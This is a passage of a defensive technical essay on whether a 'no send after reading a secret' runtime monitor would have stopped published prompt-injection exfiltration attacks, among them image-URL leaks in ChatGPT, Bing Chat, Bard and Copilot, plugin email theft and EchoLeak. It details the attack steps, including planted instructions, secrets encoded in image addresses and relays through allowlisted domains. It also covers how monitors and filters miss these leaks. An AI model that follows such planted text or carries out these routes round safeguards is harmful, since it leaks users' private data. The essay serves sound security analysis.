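# Would "no send after reading a secret" have stopped the documented data thefts from AI agents?

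## What does "no send after reading a secret" forbid, and what must a monitor see to enforce it?

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, such as file readers, mail search or web browsers. These tools can let it read a mailbox, edit a shared document or pay a bill. The model writes a tool call, which names a tool and supplies its arguments. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's context, the text it uses to choose its next step. Many agents get their tools from tool servers (also called MCP servers), which are programs that offer tools through a common connection standard, the Model Context Protocol.

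All this text reaches the model in one stream, whoever wrote it, so an outsider can plant text in a web page or email that the model will later read and may follow as if it were an instruction from its user. This attack is called prompt injection. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers published many attacks that used it for exfiltration, the transfer of private data to someone not entitled to it. Some were zero-click, meaning the victim only had to use the assistant normally. Invariant Labs, an agent security company, uses the term "toxic flow" for a harmful sequence of tool calls that prompt injection triggers, even when every tool in the sequence is trustworthy.

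The sequence matters because, as *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, a call that sends an email is not malicious in itself. Forbidding all outside email, or all access to sensitive files, would make the agent a poor assistant. The base rule is milder. It lets the agent read and send, but once the agent has read a secret, it may send nothing for the rest of the session. This is about as simple as a rule about sequences can be, and its essentials predate language-model agents by about two decades.

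### A theft in four events

In an invented example, a traveller asks an agent whether a hotel has parking. The agent can open web pages, read the traveller's files and send email. Someone has planted text on the hotel's web page that makes the agent look for the traveller's passport number.

| Event | What happens | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent opens the hotel's page, which holds the parking details and the planted text | none |
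| 2 | The agent reads a file that contains the traveller's passport number | secret read |
| 3 | The agent emails the number to a stranger | send |
| 4 | The agent tells the traveller that parking is free | none |

Each row is an event, which is one recorded step, such as a tool call with its arguments and result. A trace is the ordered list of events in one session. The label "secret read" marks an event that brings private data into the model's context, and "send" marks an event that can carry data to an outsider.

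The traveller gets a correct answer and notices nothing. A guard that inspected only event 3 would also have little evidence of a theft, since a traveller might well ask an agent to email that same number to a hotel. The base rule is an event-order rule, which allows or forbids an event according to which events preceded it, without tracking what data the event carries. Such rules are already in use. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes Invariant Labs' own product, Invariant Guardrails, as a gateway that matches patterns over the trace, such as one call followed by another.

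### Schneider's automaton

A well-known earlier version of the rule appears in Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). Schneider set out to determine exactly which security policies a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and halt the program before a bad one. One of his examples concerned mobile code, which is code that arrives from elsewhere and runs on the user's machine. To keep such a program from leaking information, a system might bar it from sending messages after it has read files. Schneider drew this policy as a two-state diagram captioned "No Send after FileRead".

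The diagram is a security automaton, with states connected by arrows that each have a condition. The automaton starts in the state "no file read" and stays there until the program reads a file. A file read moves it to the state "file read", whose only arrow loops back to it for any step other than a send. No arrow leads back to the start, so the ban on sending lasts until the program ends. If the program is about to take a step for which the current state has no arrow, the automaton rejects the run.

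Schneider's condition covers every file, secret or not. If "secret read" replaces "file read", the automaton can process the hotel trace. Event 1 opens a public web page, so the automaton stays in its starting state. Event 2 is a secret read, which moves it to the second state. Event 3 is a send. The second state has no arrow for a send, so the automaton rejects it and the passport number isn't sent.

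In Schneider's scheme the monitor then terminates the program, so the traveller would also lose event 4, the harmless answer about parking. Schneider conceded that this might look draconian, but he showed that the scheme could also let a monitor notify the program and allow it to try another step, without changing the set of enforceable policies. The base rule blocks the send and lets the session continue, as does ContrAgent, the monitor that Xiao and colleagues built for agents. ContrAgent blocks a forbidden call by default, but its operator can have it substitute a safe alternative or refer the matter to a human. It also returns a short explanation to the model.

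*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents another recent monitor, Agent-C. Before each tool call runs, Agent-C appends the proposed call to the trace so far and checks whether the longer trace still complies with a written specification. If the call fails the check, Agent-C steers the model toward one that complies.

### Two readings of "after"

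Temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences, gives the rule a precise form. It also brings out an ambiguity which the English hides. Four symbols are enough. G means "at this event and at every later one". X means "at the next event". The arrow → means "if, then", and ¬ means "not". The rule then has two readings:

- inclusive: G(read → G ¬send)
- strict: G(read → X G ¬send)

On the inclusive reading, whenever a secret read occurs, neither that event nor any later one may be a send. On the strict reading the ban begins with the event after the read. (For a trace that comes to an end, X has to mean "at the next event, if there is one". Otherwise every session that finished with a secret read would count as a violation, which nobody intends.)

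*Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a catalogue of standard formulas, uses the inclusive form for the pattern "P is false after Q". In many older applications, the choice between the two formulas made no difference because specification writers assumed that two events never coincide. If no event is both a secret read and a send, the two formulas accept the same traces.

However, a single tool call can both read a secret and send it. For example, a tool might share a secret file with an outside address and also return the file's text to the model. If this call is the first event in the session, the inclusive formula rejects it, but the strict formula accepts it and forbids only later sends, when the outsider already has the file. Schneider's automaton also accepts the call, because its starting state tests only whether the step is a read. The automaton then moves to its second state, which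 forbids sends, so it would reject a repeat of the same call.

The base rule is the strict reading, since it blocks every *later* send once a secret read has occurred. Whether the inclusive version is worth having depends on how often agents get tools that read and write in one call. If the sharing tool returned only a confirmation instead of the file's text, the private data would go straight from the user's storage to the outsider without passing through the model's context. Under the definition above, that event would be only a send, so with no secret read in the trace, both formulas would allow it.

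### Why the rule only approximates "no secret leaks"

In the traveller example, the agent might read the passport file for a good reason and then email a friend the hotel's street address. The email contains no secret, but the base rule still blocks it because the rule applies regardless of what the email contains.

This severely limits some kinds of work. A mailbox is private, so opening it counts as a secret read, and replying counts as a send. Under the base rule, then, a mail assistant cannot read a message and answer it in the same session. The rule also has no way to lift the restriction, so an agent with a long-running session that reads one private file in the morning can send nothing for the rest of the day.

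*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) compares two recorded banking sessions in which the agent makes the same three calls in the same order: it reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In one session it pays a supplier's invoice, and in the other it follows a planted instruction and pays the attacker. The data distinguishes the sessions, because the supplier's account number appears among the past transactions while the attacker's appears only in the text of an email. A rule that checks only the kinds of events and their order must therefore block both sessions or allow both.

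There is no direct measurement of how much harmless work the base rule would block, but Kekatos and colleagues tested something close enough to give a bound. They applied five general rules to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out banking, Slack, travel and office tasks while some of the tool results contain planted instructions. Each rule requires approval before a risky type of action, such as a payment, a deletion or an export of data. AgentDojo's runs contain no approvals, so in effect the rules flagged every such action. They flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks against GPT-4o, but also 29.3% of its harmless runs (36 of 123). In banking, where ordinary tasks involve moving money, they flagged 79.2% of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues consider 29.3% too high to deploy an automatic block.

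The rule on exports fired in 7 of 46 harmless runs on office tasks, about 15%, though the sample is small (the 95% interval runs from 7.6% to 28.2%). With the same list of sends, the base rule could fire on those 7 runs at most, because it blocks a send only if a secret read came first. The export rule's rate is low partly because the agent made no call that the list recognised as an export in the other 39 runs. The rate would be far higher for people who use an agent mainly to deal with correspondence, and it would rise with every new kind of event added to the list.

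No monitor of this type can remove the mismatch entirely, as Schneider explained, because whether information flowed from a secret to a message depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different. If the agent would have written "parking is free" whatever the passport number was, the message carries no information about the number. But a monitor that sees only the actual run cannot compare it with runs that did not happen. In Schneider's account, monitors said to prevent information flow therefore enforce a stronger policy, which implies the absence of flow but is not equivalent to it. "No send after reading a secret" is one such policy. A stronger policy rules out harmless runs along with the harmful ones, and in the extreme case it is perfectly secure because it forbids every run.

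Designers who find this rule too restrictive can make the monitor track the data itself. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a system that labels each piece of data with the set of people who may read it, and permits a send only if every recipient is in that set. Such a system could let the street address through and block the passport number, but it has to keep track of much more. Narrower rules about the order of events fall between these two approaches.

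### When the rule protects

So the rule blocks too much. Yet a session that obeys it is sure to leak nothing only if the monitor sees every secret read and every send, each carries the right label, and each is checked before it takes effect. Any of these conditions can fail.

Schneider's automaton captures the informal policy only if the condition called Send covers every way a program can send a message, and the condition called FileRead covers every way it can read a file. He wrote that some ways of sending are obvious but others are "buried deep within the bowels of the target", and whoever writes the policy has to find them all.

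For agents, one way out is the agent's own answer. Xiao and colleagues replayed AgentDojo runs from 22 models through ContrAgent, with a more elaborate policy than the base rule, one that traces where the target of each call came from. The policy cut the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. Of the attacks that got past it, 82% contained no malicious tool call at all. In some of these the planted text merely distracted the agent from its task, and in others the agent complied in its reply to the user. A monitor that checks tool calls has nothing to block in such a session, however good its policy. (Most of these were not data thefts, so 82% is no estimate of how often the base rule would miss a leak.)

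The monitor also needs correct labels for which tools can send data. A tool that opens web pages is mostly used for reading, but to open a page the agent must send a request to a server, and the address in that request can contain anything, including a passport number. *Environment Steering* (2026) lists sending private data along with a visit to an unauthorised outside page as one way that sensitive data can leave. If the monitor's author labelled page visits as reads, the monitor will let the number through even when it works as designed, because it doesn't count the visit as a send.

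Labelling at scale is also error-prone. Kekatos and colleagues assigned tools to types by looking for keywords in their names, then compared the results with hand-assigned labels for 54 tools. The labels matched exactly for 47. In one early mistake, they had listed "ack" as a sign of approval, but those letters also appeared in the names of unrelated Slack tools. After they fixed this and one similar error, detection of successful attacks rose from 61.6% to 70.1%. In a separate test, they kept the rules the same but tried four assignments of tools to types, and the share of harmless runs that set off a rule ranged from 26.0% to 43.9%.

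To enforce the base rule, a monitor must recognise a send before the tool runs, from the tool's name and arguments. It can usually recognise a secret read afterwards, from the result, because the send it has to stop is still to come. The monitor can inspect a result only once the result exists, and Xiao and colleagues note that withholding it from the model at that point does not undo whatever the tool did. For the base rule, this is a problem only with a combined event under the inclusive reading, where the monitor must know before the tool runs that the call will also read a secret.

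To enforce the rule fully, a monitor must check each call before it runs. Of 1,931 successful attacks in the AgentDojo replay, the rules fired before the final harmful call in 1,012 and only at that call in another 342. A monitor that checks calls in advance could act on both groups, but one that reads a log afterward would be too late for the 342, nearly 18% of the total.

Finally, the monitor must keep its memory intact. Schneider required that the monitored program be unable to alter the automaton's state or rules. The base rule's crudeness helps here. When Kekatos and colleagues tried a rule that exempted recipients already known from earlier tool results, a single planted line in the right format made the attacker look like a known contact in 94% of the flagged banking runs and 99% of the flagged office runs. They also found a repair that defeated this trick. The base rule has no exemptions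 to forge, provided that its labels depend on which tool ran and not on anything an outsider can write. The memory must also last as long as the secret does. If an agent saves the passport number in a notes file and the monitor starts afresh in the next session, that session begins with sends permitted. Opening the notes file must then count as a secret read too, or the agent can send the number out.

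### Three places to watch

Reads and sends happen in different parts of a system, so which of them a monitor can see depends on where it sits. At the tool-call layer, it sees the agent's calls, with their arguments and results. At the response layer, it sees the agent's answer before it appears on the user's screen. At the network layer, it sees outgoing requests, whether from the machine running the agent or from the user's browser.

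Data can leave through an agent's answer to the user even if the agent calls no sending tool. If the answer contains an image hosted on an outside server, the user's software may fetch the image automatically, and the request can carry data in the image's address. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* explicitly assumes that responses to the user are inconsequential, since the user is entitled to the data, so its system can check policies just before tool calls. The paper adds that where this is not appropriate, the check can come earlier, on every action the model chooses. Automatic image fetching is one reason why checking just before tool calls may not be appropriate.

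A usable label must count as sends only those answers that make the user's software contact an outsider. If every answer counted as a send, the agent could not say anything to its user after reading a secret.

The network layer has the opposite weakness. A filter there can catch the request for the image and many others that a tool-call monitor would never receive, but it has no record of what the agent read. A request to an unfamiliar server looks the same whether or not the agent read the passport file first. The filter can apply the base rule only if something at the tool-call layer reports that the agent has read a secret. Schneider saw an advantage in policies whose events all occur in a single component of a system, because only that component needs to be trustworthy and the components have less to communicate. The base rule has that advantage when the agent both reads and sends through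 its own tools, but loses it when the browser sends the data.

### From a published report to a verdict

To turn a published attack into a trace, someone writes down the steps that the discoverer established, in order, and labels them. Exact times are unnecessary, and none of the three benchmarks that Kekatos and colleagues audited records real timestamps, only the order of calls. But the trace must keep the reads. In one of their worked examples, from a collection of attack chains called STAC, the agent searches a database, reads a record, asks for confirmation and deletes. Their rules concern approvals and deletions, so the conversion drops the search and the read and keeps the other two events. This suits their purpose, but a trace without the reads can't show whether an agent broke the base rule.

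We can judge a finished trace as if a monitor had been running at the time. Xiao and colleagues show that this works for any rule whose violations can always be established from an initial part of the trace. For such a rule, replaying the complete trace finds a violation if and only if a live monitor would have found one. The base rule qualifies because the first forbidden send violates it, and no later event can undo the violation. *AgentLTL* (2026) likewise uses a single rule language both to evaluate recorded runs and to enforce rules live.

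The labels need a convention, because otherwise someone could get any verdict by changing them. Ordinary labels are based on what a tool is for. Opening the user's mail, files, calendar or private code is a secret read. Emailing, posting, uploading and sharing are sends. Opening a web page counts as reading public material, and an answer to the user is neither a secret read nor a send. Under these labels, variations on the hotel trace yield three different verdicts.

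In the first version of the theft, the agent emails out the passport number. The rule blocks this with ordinary labels, so the verdict is *stopped*. In a second version, the agent has no email tool but can open a page on the stranger's server with the passport number in the address. Under ordinary labels, the trace contains a secret read and no send. The rule blocks the leak only if page visits count as sends, so the verdict is *stopped only by relabelling*. The new label also prevents the agent from browsing the web after reading a private file. In a third version, the agent puts an image in its answer, and the traveller's chat window sends the number out when it fetches the image. A monitor at the tool-call layer receives the file read and nothing after it, so the verdict is *missed*, which always means missed at the layer being monitored. A monitor at the response layer could stop this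 leak by relabelling, if it counted an answer with an outside image as a send.

Any of these verdicts can also carry the mark *task lost*, which means that the user's own legitimate request would break the rule too. The traveller who asked about parking loses nothing, because answering that question required no private file and no email. If the traveller had also asked the agent to email the passport number to the hotel, the rule would have blocked that email as well as the theft.

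Judging whether the rule would have stopped a theft requires reconstructing what the agent did, and the quality of that reconstruction depends on the report behind it. The people who discover these attacks usually work from outside the product. They know what they planted and what arrived at their own server, but they may have to infer the tool calls in between from what the assistant displayed. If a report doesn't establish whether the read came before the send, we can't tell whether a rule about their order would have stopped the theft.

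Most of the published cases are also researchers' demonstrations, not known thefts. A demonstration is good evidence that a sequence of events was possible in a particular product at a particular time, but poor evidence of how often anyone used it against a real victim. Researchers also have little reason to publish failed attempts. Counting the published cases that the rule would have stopped therefore doesn't measure the share of real attacks it would prevent.

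"Stopped" is also a claim about one trace. In the two replay studies, Xiao and colleagues follow each recorded run only as far as the first block and do not simulate what the agent would have done next, and Kekatos and colleagues leave the agent's adaptation to enforcement for future work. An attacker who found email blocked might have planted different text and got the number out through a web address. The "task lost" mark is provisional too. It means that the request, carried out in the obvious order, would break the rule. A user willing to have the agent send first and read afterwards, or to split the job between two sessions, might still have got the work done.

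## Would the rule have stopped the image leaks from chat assistants in 2023 and 2024?

Chat assistants usually write their answers in Markdown, a plain-text notation for headings, links and pictures. To show a picture, the model writes a line containing the picture's web address, and the chat window then requests the picture from whatever server the address points to.

So anyone who controls what the model writes also controls that request. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, a post on the blog of the security researcher Johann Rehberger, explains how this becomes a leak:

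1. Planted text makes the model put an image from the attacker's server in its answer and write private text into the image's address.
2. The chat window displays the answer, and the user's browser requests the image without waiting for a click.
3. The request contains the whole address, so the attacker's server receives the private text.

The server can return a real picture so that nothing looks broken. The model has only written a line of text to its own user, and the browser sends the data. Second Thoughts' *Anatomy of a Hack* says of one of these cases that a chatbot can't send anything anywhere.

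### Four products and no sending tool

In *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*, Roman Samoilenko tested an attack on the March 2023 version of ChatGPT. The victim copies text from the attacker's website, where a script adds an instruction to it, and pastes it into ChatGPT without checking it. ChatGPT then adds a transparent one-pixel image to its answer, and the browser requests the image. In one demonstration, the image's address contained code that ChatGPT had just corrected, including a login name and password. In another, the instruction applied to all later answers, and the attacker's server received each new message the victim typed.

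Samoilenko warned that the attack was harder than it sounds. ChatGPT's answers varied from run to run. It readily copied earlier prompts or code into the address, but he had great difficulty getting it to add passwords or API keys (codes that programs use to log in) when he specifically asked for them.

These leaks involved no tool calls, so a monitor at the tool-call layer would have recorded no secret read to trigger the ban and no send to block. The verdict is *missed*.

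Rehberger independently found the same weakness a few days later, and his attack didn't require the victim to paste anything. In *ChatGPT Plugins*, a plugin (an add-on that gives ChatGPT a tool) fetches a web page containing the planted text. ChatGPT then summarises the earlier conversation, including a password-like phrase the user had typed, and writes the summary into an image address. The trace now has one tool call, but ordinary labels count fetching a web page as reading public material, so this leak is also *missed*. Rehberger reported the problem to OpenAI on 9 April 2023. OpenAI told him that image display was a feature and that it planned no changes.

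Microsoft's Bing Chat could discuss the page that the user had open. Rehberger planted text on a page that had a secret further down. The text took effect immediately, but Bing Chat wrote the image only after two more turns of conversation. The image's address carried the secret and a short summary of the page and the chat. An attacker who could place only a comment or an advertisement on a page could have stolen anything else on it. This case also counts as *missed*, because no tool call sent anything and, even if a monitor had logged the page load, ordinary labels would have marked the page as public.

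Rehberger reported the leak to Microsoft on 8 April 2023 and learned on 15 June that Microsoft had fixed it. He concluded from his own tests that at least part of the fix was a content security policy, in which a website lists the servers from which the browser may load content. Bing Chat's policy allowed images from four Bing addresses, so the assistant could still show pictures it had created for the user.

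Google's Bard, now called Gemini, already had such a policy when it gained extensions in September 2023 for reading a user's Gmail and Google documents. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* describes an attack that Rehberger worked on with Joseph Thacker and Kai Greshake. The attacker shares a document containing planted text with the victim, who chats with Bard and then brings up the document. Bard reads the planted text and writes an image whose address contains the first 20 words of the conversation. Google's policy allowed images only from certain domains, mostly its own. But Google also hosts small programs that its users write, and Rehberger wrote one that recorded whatever reached it.

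Singh writes in *How a Prompt Injection Vulnerability Led to Data Exfiltration*, published by the bug-bounty company HackerOne, that the three had this working within 24 hours of the extensions' launch. The demonstration took chat history but none of the victim's mail or files, and the only document Bard read was the attacker's own. The trace therefore has a document read and no send at the tool-call layer, so the verdict is *missed*. Rehberger reported the leak on 19 September 2023, and Google confirmed it was fixed when he asked a month later. The policy hadn't changed and images still appeared, so he supposed that Google now filtered out data in image addresses.

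The last of the four products is a code editor's assistant, an extension that sends a programmer's source code to the model along with their question. In Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot Chat*, Rehberger hid the planted text in a comment in a source file. When he asked about the file, Copilot Chat's answer included an image whose address contained details from the chat, and displaying the answer sent those details out. The model called no tool because the extension had supplied the file, so a tool-call monitor would have missed this leak too.

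Rehberger reported the Copilot leak on 25 February 2024 and received confirmation of a fix on 12 June. As far as he could tell, Copilot Chat had stopped displaying Markdown images altogether. Simon Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat* describes a narrower change, which blocked images from untrusted domains.

### Counting the picture as a send

A monitor at the response layer has a better chance of stopping these leaks. If it counts an answer with a remote image as a send, it can block the send in every leak above by withholding the answer or removing the image.

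But in the ChatGPT attacks, the user had typed the secret, so no secret read triggered the ban on sending. The obvious fix is to count the user's messages as secret reads, which is reasonable enough because they bring private data into the model's context.

Every chat begins with a message from the user, though, so with this label a secret has been read from the first event of every session. In the notation of the strict reading, the rule is G(read → X G ¬send). Since event 1 is a read, the rule requires X G ¬send, meaning no send from event 2 onward. Conversely, any trace with no send from event 2 onward satisfies the rule, whatever else is read. Event 1 is the user's message and not a send, so the formula reduces to G ¬send, which means that no answer may ever contain a remote image.

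The rule works quite well for chat assistants, since it stops all of these leaks and users lose little by it. Samoilenko showed that a user could ask ChatGPT to display a picture from another website. That request would be marked *task lost*, but most of what people do with a chat assistant doesn't depend on such pictures. However, the order of events adds nothing to the protection. An engineer could get the same result without Schneider's automaton by switching off remote images in the chat window's settings.

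We could try to avoid this collapse by labelling only some messages as secret, such as those containing a password. Order would then matter again. In the version of Samoilenko's attack that affected all later answers, the victim asked about the world's tallest building and the first American president. The rule would allow those answers, including their images. It would start blocking when the victim typed a password, which would stop the answer that would have leaked it. But something has to recognise which messages are private. A filter can look for strings that resemble passwords, but it would have a much harder time recognising a description of someone's symptoms or an unannounced business plan. Labelling would also require checking what the text contains, which the base rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

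Leaving the conversation unlabelled wouldn't help Copilot Chat much anyway. Private source code would ordinarily be labelled secret, and because people use Copilot Chat to discuss code, it receives some with nearly every question. The ban would therefore usually start with the first question.

### Whether order could have mattered for Bard

Of these products, Bard is the best suited to a rule that depends on order, because it had a tool for reading private data and could do plenty without it. Suppose opening Gmail or a Google document counts as reading a secret, but reading the conversation doesn't. A user who asks about hotels can then see pictures from the hotels' own websites, but a user who has just had Bard summarise some email can't. A plain ban on remote images would block the pictures for both users.

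The rule would have blocked the leak in the published demonstration, but more or less by accident. Bard opened the shared document with its extension for the user's files, so that step counts as reading a secret and the image that follows counts as a forbidden send. But the document contained nothing private to the victim, and the stolen words were already in the conversation. The verdict at the response layer is *stopped only by relabelling*.

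If the planted text had arrived in a YouTube video instead, the trace would have contained no secret read and the rule would have allowed the image. Rehberger had first confirmed that Bard followed planted text by pointing it to some YouTube videos, although he demonstrated the full leak only with a document. So the rule would reliably protect mail and documents that Bard had fetched, but it would protect the conversation only when the planted text came through a tool with a private label. Protecting the conversation in every case, as the victims of these demonstrations would presumably want, requires the plain ban.

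The monitor can also mislabel remote images. If it had borrowed Google's list of trusted domains, it would not have counted Bard's image as a send, because the image came from a Google domain. Willison, in *41 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, records a similar failure from 2025 in Salesforce's agent product. Its policy still trusted a domain whose registration had expired, so researchers registered the domain and received customers' email addresses through an image. An overly broad list also played a part in EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. To be safe, the monitor must count an image as a send whenever an outsider could read the request for it, whoever owns the domain.

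### When a plugin carried the data

The plugins that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in 2023 allowed a different kind of attack, which used the model's own tools for some or all of its steps.

| Plugin attack | How the secret entered the context | How the data got out | Verdict at the tool-call layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of an email | Tool call: a plugin read Gmail | Tool call: a plugin opened the attacker's web address | Stopped only by relabelling |
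| Exposure of private code | Perhaps not at all | Tool call: a plugin made the code public | Depends on whether a private read came first |
| Theft of a whole conversation | The user typed it | Tool call, then an image: a plugin stored the conversation with an outside service and the image revealed the link | Missed |

Rehberger published a screenshot of the email theft but not the planted instructions. Willison reconstructs the steps from that screenshot in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*. A plugin called WebPilot fetched a web page that contained the instructions. Zapier, a plugin that connects ChatGPT to other services, then retrieved the user's latest email from Gmail. ChatGPT put an encoded summary of the email into a second web address, and WebPilot opened it. Thacker (2023) sketched the same sequence with a password-reset email as the target.

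A tool-call monitor could have tracked this theft from beginning to end. It only needed to label page visits as sends, and the rule would have blocked the second visit.

Both visits used the WebPilot plugin, but the user wanted only the first. Banning the plugin would have prevented the theft, but it would also have made the user's request impossible. The base rule allows the first visit, because the agent hasn't read any secret yet, and forbids the second, so the user still gets the page. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* reports that Zapier changed its own plugin to require the user's confirmation, a remedy that doesn't depend on the order of events.

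The attack on private code is harder to judge because it sent nothing directly to the attacker. Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* describes a malicious web page that made a plugin called Chat with Code switch all of a user's private GitHub repositories to public. Anyone could then read the code on GitHub, so we can reasonably count the switch as sharing, and therefore as a send.

But changing a repository's setting doesn't require bringing its code into the model's context. If the agent changed the setting right after reading the web page, it had read no secret before the send, and the base rule would have allowed it. If the agent first listed the user's private repositories, that was a secret read, and the rule would have blocked the change. The visible result is the same either way. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* recounts that OpenAI later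 removed the plugin after users discussed a chat in which ChatGPT had created a GitHub issue, apparently by accident.

The third attack dealt with the difficulty of fitting a long conversation into an image's web address. In Embrace The Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT*, from September 2023, planted text made ChatGPT choose one of the user's plugins and have it record the conversation in a document, a diagram or a video with subtitles. The plugin stored the result with an outside service and returned a link. ChatGPT then put the link into an image address, and the attacker used the link to open the stored copy.

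Under ordinary labels, the rule would not have stopped the upload of the conversation. The upload counts as a send, but no secret read came before it, because the user had typed the secret. Labelling the user's messages as secret reads would stop the upload, but it would also stop every other plugin call that passes anything to an outside service, from the first message onward. The same relabelling did little harm for images, but here it would make most plugins useless. Banning remote images at the response layer would stop this attack with much less disruption. The conversation would still be uploaded to the outside service, but the attacker wouldn't receive the link.

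### OpenAI's address check, and one fix that did depend on order

OpenAI had decided not to fix the image leak, but it changed course in December 2023, a day after Rehberger again demonstrated the leak live, with a consenting victim. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, the ChatGPT web page began sending each image's address to an OpenAI service before displaying the image. If the service classified the image as unsafe, the page didn't display it, and the attacker's server received no request.

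The check still allowed some images from arbitrary servers. Rehberger tried leaking text one character at a time, with a separate image for each. Images for nine of the 36 letters and digits passed, and he was able to send out the word "hi". The method was slow, and both the user and OpenAI had a fair chance of noticing it, but he expected attackers to improve on it. He suggested limiting the number of images in an answer. The check also ran only in the web version, and OpenAI would have to add it separately to each app, including the iPhone app. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, called the solution "half-baked" and thought a creative attacker could probably still hide data in an image address.

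OpenAI didn't disclose how the service made its decisions. Rehberger wondered whether it looked for the image in Bing's search index. The web page's query included an identifier for the conversation, so OpenAI could in principle have based the decision on what the user had typed or what a plugin had read. But Rehberger's tests gave no sign of this, and as far as outsiders could tell, the decision depended only on the image's address.

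The fixes for the other three products don't seem to depend on order either. Microsoft restricted where images could come from, GitHub either did the same or stopped displaying images, and Google apparently filtered what an image address could contain. The software can apply any of these restrictions without knowing what the assistant has read. The vendors' choice is understandable, because the user's side of the conversation is nearly always worth protecting.

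Google had one protection that depended on the order of events, though this was not how it fixed the image leak. In the November 2023 tests described in Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini*, planted text could make Bard call its extensions for flights, hotels and YouTube. But in the turn when the untrusted material arrived, Bard would not call the extension that opens the user's mail and documents. Rehberger inferred that Google had foreseen the danger and blocked that call deliberately.

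This is nearly the reverse of the base rule, since it forbids reading secrets after untrusted text has come in. It could not have stopped the image leak from Bard, which took words already in the conversation and needed no further private data. It also lapsed at the end of the turn, so planted text could take effect on the user's next request. The base rule's ban does not lapse at the end of a turn, so the two-turn delay in the Bing Chat attack would not have evaded it.

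### Image display in 2026

ChatGPT still loaded some outside images in the spring of 2026. *ChatGPhish*, a report from the security company Permiso, describes an attack in which the user opens a web page in Firefox and asks ChatGPT to summarise it. Text planted on the page makes ChatGPT add a fake security alert to an otherwise genuine summary. The alert can contain a link to the attacker's website, or an image such as a QR code that takes the user's phone there. ChatGPT's website fetches the image automatically, as Permiso researcher Andi Ahmeti also told The Hacker News (2026).

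Permiso showed a smaller leak than the ones from 2023. The image request gave the attacker the user's IP address, some browser details and the time ChatGPT produced the answer, but no text from the conversation. An attacker can use this information to confirm that a particular target has read a particular page through ChatGPT, which may help in preparing a more serious attack. The attacker had written the entire image address in advance, and such an address might pass a check that would reject one containing the user's words. This is a guess, because OpenAI hasn't published its criteria.

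Even so, this small leak exposes a weakness in the order-dependent version of the rule. The browser supplies the IP address when it requests the image, so the address never enters the model's context, and summarising a public page doesn't count as reading a secret. A rule that blocks remote images only after a secret has been read would therefore let this image through, while a ban on all remote images would block it.

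OpenAI could not reproduce the problem from Permiso's first report, on 29 April 2026. It classed a fuller report on 1 May as not applicable and later as a duplicate of an issue someone else had reported. Permiso's timeline ends with publication on 29 May and lists no fix.

Other companies have also been reluctant to treat image display as a flaw. In November 2025, Willison quoted a researcher who had reported an image leak in Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Google had marked the report as intended behaviour, although its page for bug hunters listed data exfiltration in the product as a known issue it was working to fix. In Gemini, however, Google's restrictions on images and ordinary links seem to have had some effect. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* acknowledges these restrictions and describes a way to send out a user's saved information despite them, by making Gemini's browsing tool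 open an address that contains it. The assistant's own tool makes that request, so a tool-call monitor could block it.

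## Would it have stopped zero-click leaks sent by the user's browser?

In 2025 the image leak appeared again, this time in workplace assistants. These assistants search a user's mail, files and chats, so an attacker could steal much more than one conversation. The base rule should also fit them better than it fit the chat assistants of 2023. A workplace assistant has to fetch the secret, and a monitor can record that fetch as a secret read, whereas users had often typed the secret into the earlier assistants themselves.

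### How EchoLeak worked

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their organisation's own material. When an employee asks something, Copilot searches their mailbox, stored files, Teams chats and internal SharePoint websites, then adds to the model's context any passages that look relevant. Engineers call this step retrieval. The model then writes its answer. Only employees can question Copilot, but anyone can email an employee, and Copilot retrieves emails from outsiders too.

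Researchers at the security company Aim Security used this to build an attack they named EchoLeak. Their own account, Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, establishes this order of events:

1. The attacker emails the victim. The planted text reads like a request to a human recipient and never mentions AI, so Microsoft's filter for prompt injection lets it through.
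2. The employee asks Copilot about something routine. Copilot retrieves the attacker's email and places it beside internal documents in the model's context.
3. The model follows the planted text. It picks out the most sensitive information in its context and writes it into the address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's browser displays the answer and requests the image automatically.
5. The request goes to a Microsoft Teams service that fetches other web addresses on request. The service contacts the attacker's server and passes on the secret.

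The attack works without the employee opening the email or clicking anything, but Copilot has to retrieve the email, and the attacker can't know what the employee will ask. The researchers therefore wrote one long email with many sections. Each section was titled as a guide to a common topic, such as onboarding or leave of absence, and contained the same instructions. If a retrieval system cuts long texts into pieces and matches each piece against the question, every section adds another chance of a match. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for various topics but gives no success rate.

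Microsoft had also tried to stop data from leaving. Copilot removed outside links and images from its answers, but its filter missed some less common ways of writing them. The web page also had a content security policy, so the browser refused images from servers that weren't on Microsoft's list. The researchers searched the permitted addresses for a service that would relay a request. They found one in SharePoint, but it worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. The Teams service relayed requests without the victim having to accept an invitation.

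Anything in the model's context could leak this way, including the chat history and whatever Copilot had retrieved. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, write that the email could also make Copilot open internal files. In Ravia's account, the planted text refers only to data already in the context, so a trace based on the discoverers' report contains one retrieval and no further search.

### The fix and the severity scores

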